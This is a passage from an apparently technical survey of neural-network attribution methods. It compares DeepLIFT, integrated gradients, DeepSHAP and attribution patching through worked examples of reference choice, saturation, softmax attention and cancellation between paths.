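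Using background frequencies as the reference avoids the problem without changing the weights. In the simulated DNA of the 2017 paper, the letters A, C, G and T occur with frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If the letter is A, the four differences from the reference are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. They sum to zero, so adding a constant to all four weights does not change their total contribution.

The other option for DNA is to shuffle the sequence several times, score it against each shuffled copy, and average the scores. Each copy is a possible sequence with the same letters, but the shuffling breaks up most of the patterns. Averaging the scores can give a different result from scoring against one averaged reference. In the running example, the scores at (1, 1) are (2, 4) against the reference (0, 0) and (0, 6) against (1, 0), which average to (1, 5). Against the averaged reference (0.5,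 0), they are (1.2, 4.8).

Kakati and Puhan measured how much the choice of reference changes pixel rankings, using an extension of DeepLIFT for VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture as a sequence. For 1,000 photographs, they compared the rankings from several references with those from a uniform image of average colour. The logit difference to be explained was nearly the same for average colour, black, white and random noise, between 8.93 and 8.98. Yet the rank correlation with the average-colour maps was only 0.11 for black, 0.22 for white and 0.26 for noise, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Averaging over four noise images raised the noise correlation to 0.39. Rankings of single pixels are noisy, which probably lowers these correlations, and the study is a preprint on one type of model. All of these maps satisfied summation-to-delta, so that property doesn't help in choosing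 among the references.

### Choosing the target

DeepLIFT can explain a probability or the logit behind it, but summation-to-delta makes scores for probabilities hard to compare. Shrikumar and colleagues use a sigmoid output whose logit is x1 + x2, with both references at 0. The reference probability is 0.5, so the two features' scores can never sum to more than 0.5. At (50, 0), the output is almost 1, and x1 gets 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is still almost 1 (the paper misprints it as close to 0), and each feature gets 0.25. The score of x1 halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles from 50 to 100. They therefore compute contributions to the logit.

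With several classes, a feature may raise every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x→ci) = C(x→ci) − (1/n) · Σj C(x→cj).

A feature that contributes 5, 2 and 2 to three logits gets corrected scores of 2, −1 and −1, and a feature that contributes 4 to each gets zero for all three. The corrected scores for a class add up to the change in its logit minus the change in the average logit.

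### Can the same function get different scores?

Two networks can compute the same output for every possible input and still get different DeepLIFT scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fundamental weakness. They propose an axiom, implementation invariance, that requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. Their counterexample is the pair

f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) ),

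g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) ).

The networks differ only in that f subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. If x1 is below 1, both outputs are 0, and otherwise the expressions are identical. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so its multiplier is ½ for both features, and Rescale gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5. In g, the 1 is subtracted only on the x1 branch, where the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The multiplier is 2/3 on that branch and 1 at the outer ReLU, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because they depend only on the derivatives of the overall function.

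Sundararajan and colleagues' explanation is that the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of the implementation, does not hold in general for finite differences. The ratios do multiply correctly in a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel. The discrepancy arises where branches merge, because each branch's share depends on which nonlinearities come before the merger and which come after. RevealCancel happens to give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it combines finite differences in the same way, so this agreement can't be expected for every pair of networks.

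The objection is strongest when the scores are meant to describe how the output depends on the input features. Training could have produced either f or g, and nobody who saw only inputs and outputs could tell which. But the objection doesn't show that integrated gradients are the only acceptable alternative. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies certain axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and that other sets of axioms are needed to single the method out.

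#### Rescale as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues show that the difference between Rescale and integrated gradients is smaller than the objection suggests. They prove that Rescale is an ordinary backward pass with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule calls for the slope f′(z) of a nonlinear unit, Rescale uses

[ f(z) − f(z⁰) ] / (z − z⁰),

where z⁰ is the unit's input in the reference run. This ratio is the average slope of the unit between its two inputs. Rescale therefore averages each unit's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients multiply the slopes at each point of the path and then average the products. The results can differ because an average of products generally isn't the product of the averages.

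In the tests by Ancona and colleagues on image and text classifiers, the two methods usually gave very similar scores, especially in simple models. Rescale was therefore a good and much faster substitute for integrated gradients. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply one activation by another. The modified gradient has no substitute for the derivative of a product, and they illustrate the consequence with

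h = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2).

At (2, 1), with reference (0, 0), h rises from 0 to 1. Each factor is 1, so the derivative of the product with respect to either factor is also 1. The first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so x1 gets a score of 2 · ½ · 1 = 1. The second ReLU has a ratio of 1, so x2 also gets a score of 1. DeepLIFT was designed so that the scores sum to the change in output, but in this version they sum to 2 when the output changed by only 1. Ancona and colleagues advise against using it in networks that multiply units together. They did not examine RevealCancel.

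### DeepSHAP and the software

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee took up this connection from the other side. They argue that DeepLIFT's rules are intuitive but were chosen heuristically, and that only Shapley values guarantee that a score won't fall when a feature's contribution grows. Their variant, Deep SHAP, keeps the backward pass but computes the Shapley values of each small component of the network and turns them into multipliers:

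m(xj→f) = φj(f, x) / ( xj − E[xj] ),

where φj is the Shapley value of input j to the component f, and the expected value E[xj] serves as the reference.

The change matters only for components with more than one input. A lone ReLU has one input, whose Shapley value is the whole change in the output, so the multiplier is the same as in Rescale. The rules differ for a component that takes the maximum of its inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and both references are 0, the rule in the 2016 preprint gives 3 to the larger input and nothing to the smaller, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5.

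Exact Shapley values for each component don't guarantee exact values for the network. If we treat the weighted sum and the ReLU of the running example as separate components, Deep SHAP gives (2, 4). If we treat them as one, it gives the true Shapley values, (1.5, 4.5). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of Shapley values with a fixed reference, and attributes the bias to the chain rule and the local approximations. It cites a method, DASP, that had lower bias in an empirical study. DASP needs at least as many model evaluations as there are features, and up to the square of that number, while DeepLIFT needs a constant number.

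Koenen and Wright list several packages that provide attribution methods, including Captum for PyTorch, iNNvestigate for Keras and SHAP for both. Their own package, innsight, provides such methods in R. According to its documentation, Captum's DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, and SHAP uses the same ratio for nonlinear functions with one input. Evidence in favour of RevealCancel therefore doesn't automatically apply to scores from Captum or SHAP.

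### Products and normalization

The 2017 paper has no rule for products and leaves the application to recurrent networks as an open question. The 2016 preprint did contain one. For y = x1·x2, Shrikumar and colleagues expand the difference as

Δy = x2⁰·Δx1 + x1⁰·Δx2 + Δx1·Δx2

and divide the last term, the interaction, equally between the two factors. The multiplier for x1 is then x2⁰ + ½·Δx2, the midpoint between the reference value and the actual value of the other factor. In the example of Ancona and colleagues, this gives each feature ½, and the total is correct. It also corrects the attention example of Edin and colleagues, where a query of 4X times a key of 5X gave a gradient estimate of 360 for a true change of 180. With a zero reference, the multipliers are 7.5 for the query and 6 for the key, so X gets 3 · (4·7.5 + 5·6) = 180. If X falls only to 2, the rule gives 100, which is again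 exact.

Normalization and softmax combine many inputs, but each breaks down into sums, products and functions of one input, for which DeepLIFT has rules. For LayerNorm, Kakati and Puhan use the Linear rule for subtracting the mean, the Rescale rule for turning the variance into a scale factor, and the product rule for multiplying by that factor. For products of three factors, which occur in VMamba, each factor receives its own first-order term, half of each pairwise interaction that involves it, and a third of the three-way interaction. With these rules, the scores matched the logit difference to about one part in ten million.

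DeepLIFT's scores can sum exactly to the change in output and still overstate each input's effect. Take the normalization example x1 / √(x1² + x2²) at (3, 4), with (0, 1) as the reference. The output goes from 0 to 0.6, and the scale factor goes from 1 to 0.2. Under the product rule, x1 gets 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 as the numerator, and the scale factor gets 1.5 · (−0.8) = −1.2. Passing the −1.2 back through the squares gives −0.45 to x1 and −0.75 to x2. The final scores are 1.35 and −0.75, which sum to 0.6. Returning x1 alone to its reference lowers the output by 0.6, and returning x2 alone raises it by 0.35. Both scores therefore have the right sign but are more than twice the size of the measured effect.

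Relevance propagation for transformers usually uses Ali and colleagues' simpler method of holding the divisor constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes implementing this by excluding the standard deviation from the backward pass. LayerNorm's output stays the same, but the backward pass treats the layer as linear, so ordinary gradient-times-input code can compute the scores. In the small example, holding the divisor at 5 gives x1 a score of 0.6, which equals the effect of removing it. x2 gets a score of 0, even though it lowers the output.

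How the rules divide an interaction can matter as much as the total. Kakati and Puhan compared several ways of dividing the three-factor products, all of which gave exact totals. Grouping the factors in pairs produced nearly the same pixel rankings as their symmetric rule, with correlations above 0.99. Assigning each interaction to whichever factor changed last lowered the correlation to about 0.83 or 0.85. Using the reference value instead of the midpoint for the factor that carries information from one step of the scan to the next lowered it to 0.54. The calculation took 2.17 seconds per image and reference, compared with 0.027 seconds for gradient-times-input, mainly because their code used double-precision arithmetic.

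They also set individual internal mechanisms to their reference values and re-ran the model. The rank correlation between a mechanism's score and the resulting drop in the logit ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 across mechanisms and references.

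## What goes wrong when a unit saturates?

A saturated unit is one whose output barely changes when its input changes further. Its local slope is close to zero, and the backward pass multiplies by that slope, so gradient-times-input gives almost no credit to anything that acts through the unit. DeepLIFT uses the unit's total change since the reference instead. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with one ReLU and two inputs:

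h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), y = 1 − h.

For inputs of zero or more, y equals i1 + i2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the reference (0, 0), h is 1 and y is 0. At (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so h is 0 and y is 1.

The ReLU is inactive at (1, 1), so no gradient passes through it and gradient-times-input scores both inputs 0. Between the reference and the actual input, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT's multiplier for the ReLU is ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each input gets 1 · (−1) · ½ · (−1) = 0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients also give 0.5 each.

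| Inputs set to 0 | Output y | Measured drop | Gradient-times-input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| i2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 1), gradient-times-input correctly predicts the effect of removing either input alone but not of removing both, while DeepLIFT is correct only about removing both. Shrikumar and colleagues count the zeros as a failure, both for gradient-times-input and for methods that remove one input at a time. That judgement assumes the user wants to know which inputs produced the output. If the user wants to know whether the output would stay the same without i1, gradient-times-input gives the correct answer. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing attributions is correct, and that is a fair description here.

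Gradient-times-input is wrong about both the separate and joint effects of the inputs when neither is enough by itself to saturate the unit. At (0.9, 0.3), the output is still 1 and the gradient is still zero, so gradient-times-input gives both inputs a score of 0. But removing i1 lowers the output by 0.7, removing i2 lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1. DeepLIFT gives 0.75 and 0.25, which are close to the separate effects and sum to the joint effect.

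*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden unit y = 2x followed by z = min(y, 1) (the paper prints max instead of min). At x = 1, y is 2 and z is 1. The slope of z is zero there, so gradient-times-activation gives y a score of 0, but setting y to zero lowers z from 1 to 0. With only one input, single and joint removal are the same, so the score is a false negative by either test.

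### Just past a threshold

The same flat stretch causes the opposite error when the reference lies on it and the actual input does not. The threshold unit from the previous section, ReLU(x − 10), shows this at x = 10.1. Gradient-times-input gives x a score of 10.1, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, which is also DeepLIFT's score. Because x is the only input, the gradient-times-input score is about a hundred times too large.

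Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same point with ReLU(y − 1), but the input printed in their paper is slightly below 1. The ReLU is flat there, so gradient-times-activation correctly gives zero. The error they describe appears when the input is slightly above 1. At y = 1.01, the output is 0.01 but the score is 1.01.

For a single ReLU, the overshoot equals the distance between the reference and the threshold, which is 10 here. In the running example that distance was 1, and multiplying it by the output weight of 3 gave the overshoot of 3. Swapping the input and the reference swaps the two errors, because the gradient is then taken on the other side of the threshold. This matters in attribution patching, where the experimenter chooses which of two prompts supplies the gradient.

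### Attention weights

Attention weights saturate because softmax turns large differences between scores into weights close to 0 or 1. With two positions, the weight on the first depends only on the difference d between their scores:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), with slope s · (1 − s).

Suppose d is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 8 is 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a change of −10 · 0.000335 = −0.003, which is about 260 times too small. If the gradient is taken on the corrupted prompt instead, the slope is 0.105 and the predicted change from corrupted to clean is 1.05. That is a fifth too large, and it implies an attention weight of 1.17, above the maximum of 1.

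Very small attention weights are saturated too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, a rise of 6.9 brings the weight to about one half, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.007. Attribution patching can therefore miss a key that receives almost no attention on the clean prompt but would receive a lot after the patch.

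With more than two positions, Edin and colleagues write the derivative of the output z with respect to the score aj as

∂z/∂aj = sj · Σk≠j sk · (gj − gk),

where gk is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight sk. If one weight is close to 1, all the others are close to 0 and every product sj · sk is tiny. The derivative can also vanish without saturation, if the attended positions carry interchangeable information and their g values are equal.

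### Recomputing the softmax

Saturated attention affects estimates for queries and keys in particular, since these influence the output only through the attention weights. Kramár and colleagues correct the estimates by no longer treating the softmax as linear. They compute the attention weights that a patch would actually produce and use the gradient only for what follows:

Î = Σk [ sk(patched) − sk(clean) ] · ∂L/∂sk.

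For a query, the correction combines the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run and applies the softmax again. In the two-position example, suppose the metric rises by 4 for each unit of attention weight moved to the first position. Plain attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.013. The corrected estimate is −3.52, which is exact if everything after the attention weights is linear. Like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the correction uses a finite difference, but only at one operation.

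Correcting a key takes more work because it affects the attention weights of every later position. Recomputing those weights separately for each key would take computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. But changing a key alters only one score in each set of weights, and the other weights in that set all shrink or grow by the same factor, so they don't need to be recomputed one by one. Kramár and colleagues give a version whose computation grows with the square of the prompt length, as ordinary attention does. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

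Kramár and colleagues tested the query-key fix on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The clean prompt named Barcelona and left the model to supply the country, and the corrupted prompt named Beijing. They measured the effect of patching each query, key, value and head output at each position, then compared the components' ranking by measured effect with their ranking by estimate. Plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially, which is consistent with saturation being the cause. The query-key fix greatly reduced these false negatives, and it helped more here than a second correction aimed at cancellation. The result comes from one prompt pair, and the paper plots the ranks without counting the false negatives, so it doesn't give a rate to expect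 elsewhere.

The fix does not address other nonlinearities, including those in later layers. For neurons outside the attention heads, Kramár and colleagues avoid the neuron's own nonlinearity by patching its output instead of its input. The same choice made the estimate exact in the running example.

Edin and colleagues keep the gradient but calculate it for a less sharp softmax. In the backward pass, they divide the scores by a temperature of 2, which moves large weights away from 1 and small ones away from 0. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) writes this as taking the derivative of softmax(a/2) while leaving the forward pass unchanged. In the two-position example, the estimate becomes −0.088, which is 26 times the plain estimate but only a tenth of the true change. Edin and colleagues designed the method to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together, not to reproduce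 single patches, and they chose the temperature by how well it worked.

*Matryoshka attribution* summarizes their position as a claim that easily saturated softmax gradients are a major reason gradient-based attribution fails in language models. Their own results only partly support this for input-token scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they measured how much the prediction weakened when they removed the highest-ranked tokens. Omitting the temperature adjustment changed this measure by at most 0.06 in any of five models, while omitting the halving of gradients at products lowered it by 0.24 to 0.50. The temperature adjustment mattered more for some other datasets and models. Softmax saturation may also matter more for queries and keys, as in Pythia-12B, than for input tokens. Input tokens have many routes to the output that bypass any one set of attention weights.

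### How common saturation is in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception. They took 30 random photographs from ImageNet and multiplied the pixel intensities by a factor α that went from 0 to 1, which is the path integrated gradients follow from a black image. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, even where the final probability was well below 1. For most photographs, it levelled off by about α = 0.2.

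Part of this could come from the final softmax. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, note that, apart from the contributions of other logits, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of its logit multiplied by p · (1 − p). At p = 0.99, that factor is about 0.01. But Sundararajan and colleagues found that the logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too. They had expected a well-trained network to avoid saturation, because flat gradients slow learning. They hypothesize that the gradients become flat only after the network has learned the features and the input is far from the decision boundary.

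Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead a user. The network classified one photograph as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The pixels with the largest gradients at the actual image were therefore not the ones that supported the classification.

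Miglani and colleagues measured the logit's rise in three ImageNet classifiers. For a photograph of a harvester, Inception-v3's logit rose until α reached about 0.33 and then stayed nearly constant. The table gives the average α at which the logit had covered 90% and 99% of its total change.

| Network | 90% of the change | 99% of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 0.493 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.606 |
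| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 0.759 |

In all three networks, the logit rose mostly in the first half of the path, though the flat stretch was much shorter in VGG-19 than in Inception-v3. In a ReLU network without biases, the logit would not flatten along the path from an all-zero image because it is proportional to α, so the early rise depends on the biases.

A flat logit does not mean that every pixel has a gradient of zero. The slope of the logit along the path is

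d f( r + α·(x − r) ) / dα = Σi (xi − ri) · ∂f/∂xi,

and at α = 1 the right side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. If the logit is flat there, the scores must sum to nearly zero, but individual scores can still be large. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient's overall size peaked where the logit rose and stayed well above zero afterwards. Saturation in these classifiers is therefore less tidy than in the two-input network. Instead of a blank map, gradient-times-input can produce a detailed one whose positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and which explains almost none of the logit's rise.

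These measurements come from image classifiers, along a path of images that get steadily brighter. They show that the output stops changing along that path, but not that particular units have saturated. The evidence for language models, from Pythia-12B, is more direct because it concerns the effects of actual patches, but it covers far fewer inputs.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients can correct both kinds of error because the path from the reference to the input crosses the region where the output changes. In the two-input network, y rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat, so averaging the gradient gives each input 0.5. For the threshold unit at 10.1, the slope is 0 for 99% of the path and 1 for the last 1%, which gives the correct score of 0.1.

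A computer has to estimate this average from a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use evenly spaced points that include the actual input. With 20 points, only the last one lies above the threshold, and the estimate is 10.1/20, or about 0.5, which is about five times too large. With 300 points, three lie above it and the estimate is 0.101. Miglani and colleagues used 200 points per image, and each point required its own gradient evaluation. DeepLIFT gets 0.1 without sampling.

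Miglani and colleagues found that the flat part of the path, where the logit has saturated, can shape an integrated-gradients map more than the part where the logit rises, and using more integration points does not fix this. They split each path at the α where the logit had covered 90% of its change and computed integrated gradients for each part. For Inception-v3, the scores from the flat part were about 2.5 times as large in overall size as those from the rise, although they summed to only a tenth of the total. The gradients were smaller in the flat part, but that part was much longer. The complete map was therefore more similar to the map from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means the same direction) than to the map from the rise (0.63).

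Using only the first part of the path gave better maps in tests on three networks. Each map was scored by removing the highest-ranked pixels in one run and the lowest-ranked pixels in another, then measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the first part, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the flat stretch, and the other two networks gave the same order. However, the scores from the first part add up to only 90% of the logit's change, so they don't satisfy summation-to-delta exactly.

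Later methods alter the path or concentrate on its steep part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) focuses on the stretch where the logit changes quickly, after finding that gradients from the flat stretch gave poorer maps. *IG2* (2024) attributes the problem to the gradient and the path pointing in dissimilar directions on a flat stretch, which means that the path is not changing the features that matter most. It uses gradients to construct both the path and the reference, which also changes what the scores measure.

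Noise in the input is a separate problem. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) trained a network on noisy inputs to reproduce 1 − ReLU(1 − z), the function in the two-input example with z in place of the sum. Integrated gradients gave nonzero scores on the flat part, as they should, but also assigned relevance to the noise. This is an error if the scores are meant to find the signal in the data, but it may not be if they are meant to predict the effects of interventions, since a network's output can depend on noise too.

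In language models, path averaging can remove the computational advantage of attribution patching. For the change in d from 8 to −2, averaging the slope over five evenly spaced points (7, 5, 3, 1 and −1) gives an estimated change in the weight of −0.89, close to the true −0.88. One gradient at the midpoint, d = 3, gives −0.45, which is still far closer than the −0.003 from the gradient at d = 8. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found midpoint gradients more accurate than gradients from the unpatched run at most of the sites they examined inside language models. But moving one head to its midpoint leaves the other heads unchanged, so each head needs its own run.

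*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) counts S backward passes per head for a path of S steps, compared with two for a second-order correction. For 1,000 heads and five steps, that is 5,000 backward passes, whereas activation patching would measure the same 1,000 effects directly with 1,000 forward passes. Moving all the heads along one shared path needs only five backward passes, but each gradient then also reflects the changes in the other heads, so the result no longer estimates the effect of patching one head alone.

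## How can positive and negative effects hide relevance or reverse its sign?

Saturation hides a feature because a slope on the path from that feature to the output is close to zero. A feature can also receive little relevance when every slope is large, if it raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. Its score is then a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in either can make the score vanish or change sign. Signs can also be unreliable because they depend on where the encoding puts zero.

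### Offsetting inputs inside one unit

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs:

min(i1, i2) = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2).

At (3, 2), the ReLU's input is 1, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 2, to 0.

The first input, i1, affects the output directly, with a slope of 1, and through the ReLU, with a slope of −1. The two slopes cancel, so gradient-times-input gives i1 a score of 3 · 0 = 0. The second input, i2, acts only through the ReLU. Two minus signs along that path make its slope 1, so its score is 2 · 1 = 2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores because, with (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, and the ratio of these changes equals the ReLU's slope. The scores add up to the output, so the summation-to-delta check doesn't reveal the problem.

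All the credit goes to the smaller input, so a small change in i1 can switch the credit from one input to the other. At (2.01, 2), i2 gets the whole output of 2, while at (1.99, 2), i1 gets the whole 1.99. Rescale prevented such jumps in the threshold example, where a single input fed the ReLU. Here two inputs share the ReLU's multiplier, which jumps from 0 to 1 as i1 rises above i2.

The RevealCancel rule gives a different answer because it handles the ReLU's positive and negative inputs separately:

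| Step | Positive part, from i1 | Negative part, from i2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the ReLU's input | 3 | −2 |
| Change in the ReLU's output if this part comes first | 3 | 0 |
| Change in the ReLU's output if this part comes second | 1 | −2 |
| Average change | 2 | −1 |
| Multiplier | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i1, so the score of i1 is 3 − 2 = 1 and the score of i2 is 0 − (−1) = 1. These are also the Shapley values. Each score is half the drop in output from removing that input alone, because the two drops sum to 4 and the scores of a complete method must sum to 2.

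Doubling the weight on the ReLU makes the sign depend on the comparison as well. The output i1 − 2·ReLU(i1 − i2) is 1 at (3, 2). Removing i1 lowers it to 0, which suggests that i1 supports the output. Gradient-times-input and Rescale both score i1 at −3, and RevealCancel scores it at −1. A negative score is defensible because adding i1 alone to the reference lowers the output from 0 to −3, but reading the score as a prediction about removing i1 gives the wrong direction.

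Shrikumar and colleagues found similar omissions in a trained network. They inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, into simulated DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences containing both motifs, so both were relevant to that output, just as both inputs are relevant to the minimum. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The researchers judged the scores by where they had inserted the motifs and didn't measure the effect of removing them, so the result doesn't establish how much the network relied on TAL1 in each sequence.

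RevealCancel can also pass relevance back through units that never become active, whose inputs may be only noise. In the DNA network, using it in every layer produced noisier scores than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the rest. The user therefore has to judge, for each layer, whether an inactive unit's input is just noise or evidence that was outweighed by other inputs.

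### A sign set by the encoding

Shifting the input can change the sign of a gradient-times-input score, even in a model with one feature and no opposing effects, such as f = 2x. At x = 0.3, the output is 0.6, the derivative is 2 and the score is +0.6. Suppose a programmer subtracts 0.5 from every input and adds 1 to the model's bias to compensate. The input becomes −0.2 and the model becomes 2x + 1. The output is still 0.6 and the derivative is still 2, but the score is now −0.4.

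Both scores correctly predict the effect of setting the feature to zero, which lowers the output from 0.6 to 0 in the first encoding and raises it from 0.6 to 1 in the second. The sign changes because the implicit reference is different, since zero in the second encoding stands for an original value of 0.5.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, carried out this experiment on handwritten digits. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and received pixel values from 0 to 1. Their second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If the shift adds mi to feature i, changing each first-layer bias from b to

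b − Σi wi·mi

leaves every activation the same. The networks therefore had the same weights, predictions and accuracy, 98.3%. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed. Since the derivatives don't change, the shift alters each score by exactly mi · ∂f/∂xi.

The encoding also affects which pixels can receive a nonzero score. Gradient-times-input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, so a feature with the value 0 always scores zero, however strongly the output depends on it. In the first encoding, the black background has the value 0. In the second, the brightest parts of the digit have the value 0, while the background has the value −1 and can receive large scores.

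An explicit reference removes the dependence on the encoding if it undergoes the same shift as the input, because

(x + m) − (r + m) = x − r.

For f = 2x, a reference of 0 in the first encoding corresponds to −0.5 in the second, and the score is 0.6 in both. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also give matching scores in both encodings, because the shifted reference produces the same activations. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for integrated gradients. A black reference, defined as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data, gave identical maps for the two networks. An all-zero reference gave different maps, because zero meant black for one network and white for the other.

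Kindermans and colleagues then found a shift for which the black reference also failed. Instead of adding the same number to every pixel, they added a picture of a checkered box and adjusted the biases as before. The uniform image defined by the lowest pixel value then no longer corresponded to a black picture in the original encoding, so the checkered pattern appeared in the maps. When they added a drawing of a cat instead, a cat appeared as the explanation for a digit. They take this as evidence that the reliability of such methods depends on the choice of reference. The examples don't count against a reference that is shifted along with the data, but they show that a rule such as "use the minimum value" may not produce one. A user would notice a cat in an image map, but might miss a comparable distortion in an audio or language model.

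A feature equal to its reference value scores zero, so a black reference gives no relevance to the blank areas that distinguish a 3 from an 8. That score is correct for the effect of setting those pixels to black, since doing so changes nothing. Showing that the blank areas matter would require a reference in which they are filled.

#### Hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that three measures of a hidden unit's importance can also give it the wrong sign, but their examples don't apply equally to all three. The first measure is the unit's activation, which can't distinguish a unit that raises the output from one that lowers it because a ReLU's activation is never negative.

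Their example of a sign reversal uses a second measure, internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path from the reference without multiplying it by the unit's change. If a hidden unit computes y = −x and the output equals y, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is 1 throughout, so internal influence gives the unit +1. Gradient-times-activation, the third measure, gives the correct −1 here because the activation is −1.

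Against gradient-times-activation, Dhamdhere and colleagues work out only an overshoot just past a threshold, and state that the example extends to wrong signs. It does, for instance in

g(y) = 3·ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y).

The output falls as y increases from 0 to 1, then rises with a slope of 2. At y = 1.2 the output is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and setting y to zero raises it by 0.6. The unit has therefore lowered the output, but its gradient-times-activation score is 1.2 · 2 = +2.4. DeepLIFT gives −0.6, because y is the only unit in its layer and receives the whole change. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that incorrect signs also occur in a trained sentiment classifier.

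### Direct and indirect paths

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. A component in an early layer therefore affects the logits directly, through what it adds to the total, and indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. These effects can oppose each other, for example when a later layer compensates for a change in an earlier one.

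Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of +1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect of −0.90. Activation patching measures the total effect, which is 0.10. Attribution patching estimates the direct effect fairly well because that path is nearly linear, but the indirect path passes through attention and other nonlinear operations.

| Error in the indirect estimate | Indirect estimate | Estimated total |
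|---|---|---|
| none | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too large | −1.08 | −0.08 |

Here, a 10% error in one path removes 90% of the estimated total, and a 20% error reverses its sign. The gradient along each path can still be nearly right, unlike in a saturated unit.

Kramár and colleagues address these false negatives with a method called GradDrop. For each of the model's L layers, it repeats the backward pass with no gradient flowing through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This removes every path through that layer from the estimate and so breaks up any cancellation that depends on it. GradDrop then combines the L estimates Îℓ:

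ĉ(n) = 1/(L − 1) · Σℓ | Îℓ(n) |.

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the estimates is always zero, the one that drops the component's own layer.

In the example with a 10% error, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10, ten times the plain estimate. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, since with 36 layers the result would be about 0.04. GradDrop is therefore better for moving a component up the ranking than for estimating the size of its effect, and it loses the sign because it takes absolute values.

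GradDrop could also inflate the scores of unimportant components. Kramár and colleagues argue that this inflation is usually limited, because most components' effects don't depend on most layers, and dropping an irrelevant layer leaves the estimate unchanged. They think scores are unlikely to be inflated more than about threefold, since that would require a lot of cancellation between paths. GradDrop needs L backward passes instead of one, or about L/2 if the software reuses intermediate results.

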